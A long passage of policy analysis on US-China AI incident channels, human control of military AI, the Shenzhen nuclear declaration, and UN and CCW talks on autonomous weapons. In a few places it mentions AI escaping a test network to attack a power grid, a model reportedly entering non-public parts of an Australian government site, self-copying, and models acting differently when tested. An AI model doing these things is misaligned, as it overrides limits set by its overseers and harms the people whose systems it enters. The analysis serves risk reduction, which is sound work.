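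The agreement is a minimal form of risk reduction, and the omissions in its two versions matter more than the differences between them. Neither version defines an incident, names the officials in charge, mentions weapons, or promises to share information about any particular model.

The Chinese list also includes, in a separate paragraph after its eight numbered items, an agreement between the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), an Associated Press report, also treats this as separate from the AI channel. A military AI accident, such as a drone firing without orders, could therefore fall under either arrangement, and an officer might lose time working out which one to use.

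### Bessent's account of a wider pledge

On 10 November, before the leaders met in Shenzhen, Bessent described the American plans in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. Besides sharing testing methods and creating the alert line, he wanted the two countries to exchange practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command" of AI, The Straits Times reported. China's public summary of the September agreement had not listed human control as a subject for the talks, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

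On 20 November, the day after the meeting, Bessent said in a CNBC interview that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview he rephrased this, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

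These are different promises. Many warships carry guns that can detect and shoot down an incoming missile automatically, because a sailor would be too slow. A rule about any military decision might forbid using the guns in automatic mode, while a rule about launching major operations would still allow it. The narrower rule would also let a general approve an attack by a thousand drones that then chose their own targets. Bessent seems to have been speaking loosely, and it is much easier to imagine two armed forces accepting the narrower version.

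No published Chinese text confirms either version. In Xinhua's summary of the meeting, Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks, and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The summary presents this as Xi's view, not as something the two leaders agreed, and does not mention military decisions. Xi had used almost the same words about human control in September, when nobody announced a military pledge.

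According to Sputnik, Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together, but the remark it quotes is not about military AI. The three-way declaration from Shenzhen does not mention AI.

| | Lima, November 2024 | Bessent's account, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Using nuclear weapons | "Any military decisions" or "major" operations |
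| Role for humans | Control | Involvement |
| American source | White House summary of the meeting | Television interview with the Treasury secretary |
| Chinese source | Official summary of the meeting | None that mentions military decisions |

If Bessent is right, the new pledge covers far more than the Lima commitment, since a nuclear strike is only one kind of major military operation. But it requires less human control, because an officer who only supervises a system is involved in its decisions without necessarily controlling them. The Lima commitment is also much better documented, because both governments published it in the same terms.

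Most likely, Trump and Xi exchanged general remarks about human control, and Bessent described them in more specific terms than Xi would have used. But Xi may have agreed to exactly what Bessent said, and Chinese officials may have preferred not to publish it, perhaps because their armed forces had not approved the wording. Either way, anyone planning around the pledge should treat it as unconfirmed. Udinmwen (2026) noted on 28 November in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the pledge would work. Checking compliance would be even harder, which is a problem for any pledge of human control.

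The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could clear this up by publishing matching texts that repeat the Lima sentence or contain a broader one.

### What happened to the November round?

It is unclear whether the November round took place as a separate meeting. On 8 October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman Mao Ning referred the reporter to the responsible department, according to Beijing Daily. EconoTimes reported that the governments had not announced a date as of 17 November.

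Five days after the Shenzhen summit, Caixin still described the November round of the dialogue as due, which suggests that Chinese observers did not count the summit as that round. They could have counted it, since Bessent had said that the meeting would "advance" the dialogue, and He Lifeng, who led the Chinese team in New York, was in the room when Trump met Xi. When Caixin's report appeared, officials had less than a week left to meet on schedule.

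By the time of the summit, the dialogue had produced no rules for the channel and no agreed list of risks. Outside experts had modest hopes for it. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports on an October discussion at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wanted the November round to make the dialogue structured and continuing, and to produce a way to communicate about AI incidents that cross borders. Kyle Chan of Brookings hoped for the same two things and thought both were feasible. A delay of a few weeks would matter little if officials then agreed on how the channel should work.

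### What an incident channel needs

The channel might be intended for cases such as an AI agent escaping from a Chinese company's test network onto the internet and breaking into the control system of an American power company. American defenders would see an intrusion from China but could not tell whether it was an accident, a crime or the start of a war. Beijing could use the channel to tell them that the program had escaped during a test, how to recognise it and how to stop it. In an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche fears that one country will mistake such a technical failure for an attack.

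The two governments need at least four things for the message to arrive in time and help, and they have made very little of this public.

| Requirement | What the governments have made public |
|---|---|
| A threshold for sending a message | Bessent refers to "serious incidents". Neither government has defined one. |
| Staff on both sides | No office or officials named |
| Authority to answer and act | No procedure for what happens after an alert |
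| Protection against misuse | Nothing |

The two sides need a threshold for reporting AI incidents. Officials will soon stop reading the messages if they cover every odd thing an AI system does, but the first message may come too late if the other side reports only disasters. Berkowitz pointed out in September that it was not clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The American proposal to report threats to national security does not help much, since governments routinely stretch that phrase. A better rule would describe events an engineer can observe, such as an AI system copying itself outside its developer's control or entering a network in another country without permission.

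Chan suggests that the two governments start without any such rule, with "selective sharing" of limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, and share more over time. This would be much easier to agree on, but each government could stay silent about the incidents that embarrass it most, which are often the ones the other side most needs to hear about. Yuyuan Tantian wants firmer rules, including deadlines, a list of the information to share and consequences for failing to report. It argues that without reports, nobody can build up the record of cases needed to learn how the risks are changing.

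An alert line between governments needs an office in each country that is staffed around the clock by people who can read the other side's language, understand a technical description of an AI model, and reach the AI companies. Alerts will be late if companies are slow to report incidents to their own governments. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government did not hear about it until September. A rival could wait longer than Australia, a US ally, did.

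The official who receives the message needs the authority to tell the people defending the network, and probably the military, that the intrusion may be an accident. An official who can only pass the message upward may hold that crucial fact for hours while the armed forces prepare to respond. The sender needs the authority to order a company to shut a system down, or at least to promise credibly that somebody will. Both governments would have to settle these powers at home, and they could do so without waiting for the next round of talks.

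**Protection against misuse.** A government could attack on purpose and then use the channel to call it an accident. Suppose American officials detect an intrusion by a Chinese AI system and think an accident and an attack equally likely. They expect Beijing to report 90% of accidents, but also to pass off 10% of attacks as accidents. If a message arrives, the chance that the intrusion was an accident is:

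0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%

If they expected Beijing to pass off 90% of attacks as accidents, the same message would leave the chance at 50%, and the channel would be useless. The best protection is for messages to include information an attacker would not want to give away, such as how to find and remove the program, so that a government could not lie about an attack without ruining its own operation.

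If no message came, the chance of an accident would fall to 10% in the first version of the example. But suppose that Beijing learns about only half of its companies' accidents in time to report them. It would then report 45% of all accidents, and the chance of an accident after a silence would be 0.55 ÷ (0.55 + 0.9), or about 38%. American officials who assumed that Beijing always knew what its companies were doing would be much too quick to conclude that they were under attack. A channel could therefore make a crisis worse if the governments opened it before working out how companies would report to them.

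A government could also misuse questions about an incident to learn how the other side's models or defences work. Criminals could try to send false messages, so each office must be able to confirm who is writing. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 used teleprinters instead of telephones, partly because people misunderstand speech more easily than text. AI can now imitate voices well, which seems to strengthen the case for written messages with proper authentication.

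### Would anyone in Beijing pick up?

China has often refused to talk to the United States when a crisis was at its worst. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which Washington called a mistake. China's president, Jiang Zemin, would not take Bill Clinton's call for days, although the two countries had agreed the year before to set up a hotline between their presidents. In April 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and landed on the island of Hainan, American officials spent hours trying to reach someone in Beijing who would answer.

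The two defence ministries agreed on a direct telephone link in 2008, but it did not ensure that they would talk. China cancelled several military dialogues in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States, Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China declined, and its defence ministry later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere.

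Chinese commanders sometimes take calls at tense moments. General Mark Milley, then the top American military officer, spoke to his counterpart Li Zuocheng in October 2020 and again in January 2021, when Chinese leaders reportedly feared that the United States might attack. But staff arranged those calls in advance, and an AI incident might not leave time for that.

The silences have several possible explanations. Chinese officers may lack permission to say anything until the Communist Party's leaders have decided what happened and who is to blame. Beijing may also refuse to talk as a punishment, much as it suspended the nuclear consultation in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan. Some Chinese officials have argued that crisis lines make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate close to China, which they would rather discourage.

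The last of these reasons, that a hotline might encourage ships to sail closer to China's coast, hardly applies to AI incidents. China would also need a way to explain accidents caused by its own companies, so Beijing may be more willing to use this channel than the military ones. But Chinese officials would still need permission from their superiors to use it. And if Chinese leaders closed the AI channel whenever Washington sold weapons to Taiwan, it would be unavailable when an intrusion is most likely to look like an attack.

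The two offices could test the line by exchanging a message every day, as Washington and Moscow have long done on their hotline, and by holding an unannounced drill once or twice a year. If Chinese staff answered a drill during an unrelated dispute, that would be better evidence of the line's reliability than any promise. If they didn't, American planners would know not to rely on it.

### Chips, copying and trade

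Washington is trying to slow China's AI industry while discussing AI safety with Beijing. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was still the H200, Nvidia's second tier, and that Chinese companies were ordering few of them while trying to build their own. Also on 16 November, Mao Ning criticised "closed and exclusive" circles in AI in response to a question about a supply-chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries, China News Service reported.

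Xi raised the general complaint with Trump in September, saying the right approach was to "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". It must seem odd to Beijing that a government trying to keep China from building the most capable AI systems also says the two countries share a responsibility for AI's dangers. In Washington's view, the controls are also a safety measure, since they limit what the Chinese armed forces can build.

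The dispute over copying is more directly about the models themselves. Shortly before the May summit, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Chinese entities in a memo of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Much of the argument concerns distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Next Web reported that three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of it on 8 September, twelve days before the New York talks. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though the biggest American developers forbid rivals to distill their models. In talks in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown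 rivals* (2026).

This makes American officials wary of the exchanges that Bessent proposed. To compare methods for testing advanced models, engineers have to reveal some of what the models can do and where they fail. Sheehan thinks some useful subjects are safe enough to discuss, such as how to build test environments that a model can't escape from, and how to test a model that behaves differently once it recognises a test. Neither requires anyone to hand over a model. Chan would also start with technical information that isn't sensitive, but he warns that distrust could delay even this.

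Mao's answer in October suggests that the Chinese foreign ministry, which led the Geneva meeting in 2024, is no longer running the talks. Putting trade officials in charge has advantages, because Bessent and He already meet regularly, have their leaders' attention, and can get an item onto a summit's agenda within days. But they are also bargaining over tariffs, farm goods and chips, so they may be tempted to trade a concession on AI safety for one on soybeans, or to let the AI dialogue lapse when a tariff truce ends.

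A bigger weakness is that the armed forces seem to be absent from the talks. Accounts of the New York talks name no military officers. Xinhua's list of Chinese officials at the Shenzhen meeting names Xi's chief of staff, the foreign minister, He Lifeng and the Communist Party chief of Guangdong province, but it ends with "and others", so an officer may have been there. Neither Bessent nor He commands any weapons, and Bessent is the only official publicly known to have described the pledge on military decisions in detail. If the two armed forces complete their separate memorandum on crisis communication, they could add AI to it, which would involve the people who would have to carry out the pledge.

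Trump has been reluctant to accept new limits on AI. Hours before he met Xi in September, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. Two days earlier, he had told the UN that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control AI. After the summit, Kratsios welcomed dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

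Trump sounded different on 20 November, when he spoke of drawing up safety rules with Xi. He may have changed his mind, or he may not see an understanding between two leaders as the kind of limit he objects to. His earlier position is compatible with an incident channel, which restricts nobody, but would be harder to reconcile with a rule that stopped American companies from releasing a model.

### Why they talk anyway

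Bessent says the American reasons are to guard against risks that both countries face and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also says that the American lead in AI is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people use in cyberattacks. He sees no contradiction between these positions, and there is little, because a country that expects to stay ahead in AI can still want to know when something has gone wrong with its rival's systems.

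American interest may also have grown because Chinese models have become more capable. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the best ones were about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, compared with 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year, China Daily reported. As Chinese companies also become able to build dangerous systems, Washington can handle a smaller share of accidents at home and has more to gain from hearing about those in China.

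China's government describes the dialogue as a duty of the two leading AI powers and an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). The first description flatters Beijing by presenting China as an equal. In nuclear talks with the United States and Russia, China would have the smallest arsenal and the most to disclose. In AI talks it is nearly level with the United States, and so far nobody has asked it to accept a cap or an inspection. These differences probably explain much of why Beijing agreed to AI talks but refused nuclear ones.

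Chinese officials also want more than a bilateral hotline. On 28 September a foreign reporter asked Guo Jiakun whether China had given up its broad, multilateral approach to AI for the narrower American one. According to Sputnik, Guo replied that the UN should remain the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to keep talking to Washington. Yuyuan Tantian likewise suggested using the November talks to bring more countries' voices into the discussion. Kratsios has ruled out the kind of global arrangement Beijing wants, so the two governments can agree on a bilateral channel while hoping for different results from it.

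Chan thinks the official status of the talks is valuable in itself, because Chinese officials and experts need a signal from the top before they can engage. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the working groups and military contacts agreed in September looked like an attempt to make stability depend less on the two leaders' personal relationship. The AI channel would serve that purpose well if officials below the leaders get the authority to run it.

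## What have forums that include all three powers achieved?

Larger forums that include the United States, Russia and China have produced shared statements about nuclear war and years of discussion about autonomous weapons, but no limits on nuclear forces or military AI. In Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date. Two days later, in Geneva, Russia and the United States blocked a UN conference from opening treaty negotiations on weapons that choose their own targets.

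### The P5 and its statement of 2022

Diplomats from the P5 have met since 2009 to discuss nuclear weapons, with the countries taking turns as chair. Their best-known early product was a glossary of nuclear terms, published in 2015 after several years of work. A shared vocabulary helps when governments mean different things by "strategic stability", but the glossary was a modest result for countries that own most of the world's nuclear weapons.

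On 3 January 2022 the five leaders issued a joint statement on preventing nuclear war and avoiding arms races. They affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had agreed on in Geneva in 1985. They also said that they did not aim their nuclear weapons at one another, that each would strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised or unintended use, and that all five would look for diplomatic ways to prevent an arms race.

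Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days later and began hinting at nuclear use, as Croucher (2026) points out in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*. The statement included no way to verify compliance and no procedure for calling a meeting if one of the five seemed to break its promises. It is hard to say what the statement achieved. Russia has not used a nuclear weapon, but its leaders had much stronger reasons for restraint than the statement. Other governments could at least quote it when criticizing Moscow.

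The Trump administration has shown interest in the P5 format. In February 2026, after separate meetings with Russian and Chinese officials, the State Department official in Geneva called it the natural next step. The format has advantages for all three powers. The talks would include China, as Washington wants, and also Britain and France, whose weapons Moscow wants counted. Beijing would be one of five participants, which is more comfortable than joining two experienced powers as the newcomer.

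The P5 looks better suited to risk reduction, such as shared rules for launch notices, than to arms control. It has never negotiated a limit on any weapon, and any limits would have to be acceptable to five governments whose arsenals range from a few hundred warheads to several thousand. Britain and France could object, as China does, that the largest arsenals should shrink first.

### What the three leaders promised in Shenzhen

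Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump talked for about 90 minutes in Shenzhen but put little in writing. Their Declaration toward Peace (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026) has an opening paragraph and four numbered points. The first three concern UN reform, supplies of refined fuel, and the immunity of state officials from international courts. The fourth covers nuclear weapons in two sentences.

| | P5 statement, January 2022 | Shenzhen declaration, November 2026 |
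|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Nobody can win one and nobody should fight one | The same |
| Targeting | The five do not aim their weapons at one another | Nothing |
| Unauthorised or unintended use | Each will strengthen its own safeguards | Nothing |
| Arms race and disarmament | Repeats the duty to negotiate on both | Nothing |
| Further talks | A general intention to use diplomacy | A three-way dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation |
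| AI | Nothing | Nothing |

The new text is weaker than the old one on three of these six subjects. It is stronger only on further talks, because the leaders promised a specific dialogue on named subjects. That promise matters mainly because China's foreign ministry had said in April that it had no interest in the strategic stability dialogue Washington was proposing.

Reducing nuclear risks does not require anyone to give up weapons, which is presumably why China could sign. Preventing proliferation, the other subject, appeals to governments that have nuclear weapons and do not want others to get them. These governments disagree sharply about individual cases, above all Iran, which the United States and Israel attacked in February. Even so, the dialogue could easily spend its first meetings on other countries' weapons and never discuss the participants' own.

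The declaration sets no timetable and names nobody to run the dialogue. Croucher contrasts it with the 1987 Reagan-Gorbachev summit, whose joint statement praised a deal to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. Those centres had staff and equipment, and the two countries used them for decades to exchange notifications.

The leaders discussed deeper disarmament. According to Reuters, Trump said at the start of the meeting that nuclear weapons were "not an easy thing" to give up. Xi repeated his call to ban and eliminate them. The declaration reflects neither remark.

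Its omission of AI is less surprising, because Trump and Xi already had their own AI dialogue and neither had an obvious reason to let Putin into it. AI could still come up in the promised talks. False alarms from warning software and cyberattacks on command and control are both nuclear risks, so any of the three powers could raise them under the agreed heading. Russian officials could also point to the opening paragraph, which commits the leaders to "maintaining strategic stability", a term that Moscow uses broadly.

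Croucher thinks the document is probably worthless. Daryl Kimball called the sentence about nuclear war positive but also asked for "action on disarmament diplomacy". Kimball's view seems fairer. The leaders gave up very little by making the promise, but American officials can now ask Beijing to honour a sentence that Xi endorsed.

The next day, Sergei Ryabkov replied that he saw no grounds for expecting formal arms-control talks, but this did not rule out the risk dialogue. RIA Novosti reported that he thought it too early even to discuss a format for negotiations, though Kommersant adds that he thought the leaders' meeting might bring a detailed examination of the subject closer. Still, he did not use the reporters' question to say when the risk dialogue would start.

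Wang Yi sounded warmer, speaking of a "new paradigm" for relations among the three powers and saying they would keep coordinating at working level. Working-level officials would have to arrange the first meeting, and an announcement of its date and delegation heads would be the first real evidence that the dialogue exists.

### Military AI outside the UN

Governments have discussed military AI both inside and outside the UN. The main forum outside the UN is the series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands and South Korea co-hosted the first summit in The Hague in February 2023. The organisers brought together companies, academics, military officers and diplomats, but they did not invite Russia, because of the war in Ukraine.

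At the first summit, in The Hague, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a "call to action". It asked governments to develop and use military AI responsibly but required nothing specific of them. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries, including the United States, endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action". China attended but did not endorse it. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, and neither the United States nor China did.

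China withdrew its support when the call to action became a blueprint, which is consistent with support falling as the texts get more specific. The United States accepted the blueprint under Joe Biden and rejected the next document under Trump, so the change of president probably explains its shift better than the wording does. In A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the difficulty as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government would like restraint but fears being the only one to practise it. The summit never included Russia, so it was poorly placed to solve that problem for European armies.

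The Biden administration also launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the Hague summit. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. The declaration is not binding, but it sensibly asks armed forces to test their AI systems properly, train the people who use them, review new weapons for legality, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

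The first version, from February 2023, also said that states should keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. The version that other countries began endorsing in November 2023 left this out. "Informing" would have covered early warning and the advice given to a president, which is where AI is most likely to enter nuclear decisions. The sentence that Biden and Xi agreed on in Lima a year later covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and no text that both Washington and Beijing have accepted goes as far as the wording the United States dropped.

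### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The longest-running discussion takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 members include all three powers. For more than a decade, the members have discussed lethal autonomous weapons systems, which can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations on an agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

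The convention's members decide by consensus, so one objection is enough to stop a proposal. Agreement would be hard even if every government were well disposed. If each of the 128 members had an independent 99% chance of accepting a text, all of them would accept it only about 28% of the time. In practice, diplomats adjust a text until the last objector accepts it, so the most reluctant government has the most influence on the wording.

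In early September 2026, members agreed on a text defining these weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). A review conference in November was supposed to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for one. Guterres asked in a video message for "clear prohibitions and restrictions", as Deen (2026) reports in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*.

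*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happened. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but his description of the result matches news agency reports. Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday. A clear majority nevertheless backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark words they have not agreed on.

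The majority then gave way gradually. On Friday the proposed protocol became a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand, and later an "instrument" that might or might not be binding. At about two on Saturday morning, delegates considered a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions had been removed.

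The final decision gives a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to work out an instrument, and the members will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate prohibitions, while Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons.

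Russia is partly right, because the laws of war apply to every weapon, and an army that fires at civilians breaks them whether a soldier or a program picked the target. But most governments at the conference replied that nobody wrote those laws with automated targeting in mind. Suppose a commander releases a hundred drones over a town, and an hour later one of them mistakes a bus for a troop carrier. The law forbids attacks directed at civilians but is much less clear about how far the commander had to foresee this mistake. A new rule could settle that by limiting how long or over what area such weapons may search for targets.

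China's position lies between those of the majority and the objectors. In a 2022 working paper for these talks, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. It described unacceptable weapons as ones that, among other things, cannot be switched off, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon has to meet all of these conditions, the ban would cover almost nothing an army would want to buy, and China could support it in principle without giving up any weapon it is likely to build.

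The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome a significant step forward. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risks, complained that states had merely agreed to keep talking "for the 14th year". A diplomat quoted in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, was glad that a binding protocol at least remained possible. A protocol is still possible, but Russia and the United States can each veto it in 2028, as they could in 2026.

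Countries that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate one outside the CCW, as countries did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 after similar frustrations there. About 100 countries support binding rules, which is enough for a respectable treaty. But the United States, Russia and China never joined either of the earlier treaties, and they would probably stay out of this one too. A treaty without them might still make autonomous weapons less acceptable and harder to sell, but it would do little about a crisis between nuclear powers.

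### How the three vote in the General Assembly

No country has a veto in the UN General Assembly. Its resolutions are not binding, so a vote commits a government to little, but it is a useful indication of where that government stands. The table gives votes for, against and abstaining. The 2023 figures come from the First Committee, which handles disarmament, and the others are final votes.

| Resolution | Result | United States | Russia | China |
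|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 | 164–5–8 | For | Against | Abstained |
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 | 166–3–15 | For | Against | Abstained |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 164–6–7 | Against | Against | Abstained |
| Military AI, 2025 | 167–5–5 | Against | Against | Did not oppose or abstain |
| AI in nuclear command and control, 2025 | 118–9–44 | Against | Against | Did not oppose |

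Support for UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons has hardly changed in four years. In autumn 2026, 163 states supported the latest one, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Action Treaty* (2024) and Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* give the totals for the first two years, and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* gives the 2025 votes. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) lists the countries that opposed the 2024 resolution or abstained.

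The United States voted for a resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed a similar one a year later, according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025). It said that the later text "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards a global governance regime with centralised control of AI. This was a strong reaction to a resolution whose main new proposal was three days of informal exchanges in Geneva. The Dutch delegate who introduced it said that its sponsors did not "presume a fixed endpoint", according to a United Nations transcript. But the American concern had some basis, since the agenda for those exchanges included possible new norms and next steps.

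The opponents seem to dislike where these resolutions might lead more than what they contain. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* lists the results of the Assembly's separate votes on 11 paragraphs of the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons. Six countries voted against the whole resolution, but no country voted against five of the paragraphs, and none of the 11 drew more than five votes against.

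About 94% of the countries that voted supported the general resolution on military AI, but only 69% supported the one on nuclear command and control. Most of the difference came from abstentions. Many of the abstainers were probably allies that rely on American nuclear protection and did not want to tell Washington how to provide it.

The nine opponents included four of the P5: the United States, Russia, Britain and France. The American, British and French governments had already promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the resolution went further. It demanded human control and oversight "over command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons", according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). That covers sensors and communications as well as the final order. A government that already automates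 some of this work may not want to promise human control over every part of it, or to let countries without nuclear weapons define what control means.

China was the only P5 member that did not vote against the text. This is weak evidence that it supports the demand, since it may have been among the 44 countries that abstained. But it suggests that Beijing saw no need to join the others in opposing a text so close to what Xi had accepted in Lima.

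The UN has kept working on the subject despite these objections. In October 2026 it announced a new initiative on military uses of AI, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026).

### Does the usual summary hold?

Roughly, China prefers UN forums and broad principles, Russia opposes new binding rules and separate forums, and the United States distrusts international control of AI. This is a common summary, but the votes suggest better explanations.

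China seems to care less about who hosts a forum than about whether the resulting text could restrict Chinese weapons. It speaks of the UN as the most important forum, and *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that in October 2026 it published a plan for UN-centred AI rules called the Xiong'an Vision. But it abstained three years in a row on UN resolutions about autonomous weapons, which contained no binding limits. It also endorsed the first REAIM document, which came from outside the UN, and this year it agreed to a bilateral AI channel with Washington.

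Russia has the most consistent record, having voted against every resolution in the table. It justifies these votes by saying that the CCW is the right place to discuss autonomous weapons, but in November it blocked negotiations there too. Russia does not oppose binding rules in general. In 2008 it and China proposed a treaty against placing weapons in space, and in 2025 the Assembly backed a resolution supporting work on that draft by 123 votes to 52, after the United States and other countries had asked for a vote. Russia is evidently much keener on binding rules for weapons in which it fears an American lead than on rules for weapons that it might use in Ukraine.

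Russia does not always resist UN action on AI. In late November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian resolution on governing AI by 79 votes to 57. The text excludes military uses. Kommersant reported that Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, said it had the support of countries that wanted a digital future free from the dictates of certain states and corporations. The United States and the European Union objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The full Assembly is due to consider the resolution in December.

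Even the discussion of civilian AI has deteriorated. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on civilian AI without a vote, an American one on safe and trustworthy systems and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop their AI capabilities. Two years later, a Russian text on non-military AI divided members almost as badly as some nuclear questions do.

American distrust of international control is mainly the policy of the current administration. Biden's diplomats voted for the resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024 and wrote a declaration of their own. Trump's diplomats vote with Russia, but for a different reason. Washington objects to global governance, while Moscow argues that existing law is enough. A future president could easily reverse the American vote, but nothing since 2023 suggests that Russia's will change soon.

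Even this administration accepted the weak mandate in Geneva, although the United States alone could have blocked it. American diplomats may have reasoned that a slow process in which they had a veto was better than pushing 100 countries toward a faster one in which they did not.

The three powers have accepted the same texts on military AI only in forums where each had a veto. In 2019 the members of the CCW agreed by consensus on 11 guiding principles, including that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. They added the definition of autonomous weapons in September 2026 and the mandate in November. So far, none of these texts has required any of the three powers to change what it builds.

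### New calls in November 2026

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised outside testing of AI systems "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign. The alerts overlap with the AI incident channel that those two governments agreed on in September, and nothing obvious prevents the two systems from using the same definition of a serious incident.

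Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November Guterres asked governments to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. His chances of getting all three powers to join one look poor. He had just missed his deadline for negotiations on autonomous weapons, a narrower subject that diplomats had discussed for more than a decade. Trump had also told the UN in September that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control AI. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide whether to keep the new deadline.

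## Which tools of nuclear arms control can be applied to military AI?

Most of the tools used to verify New START would work poorly on military AI. Negotiators designed them to count missiles and bombers, but an army can copy or change software without moving anything a satellite could see. Inspectors might be able to detect the largest AI training runs, which need tens of thousands of chips, but not a small program that picks targets. Governments could much sooner adapt some Cold War agreements that needed very little inspection, such as those on hotlines, launch notices and rules for warships that met at sea.

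### How the two countries checked New START

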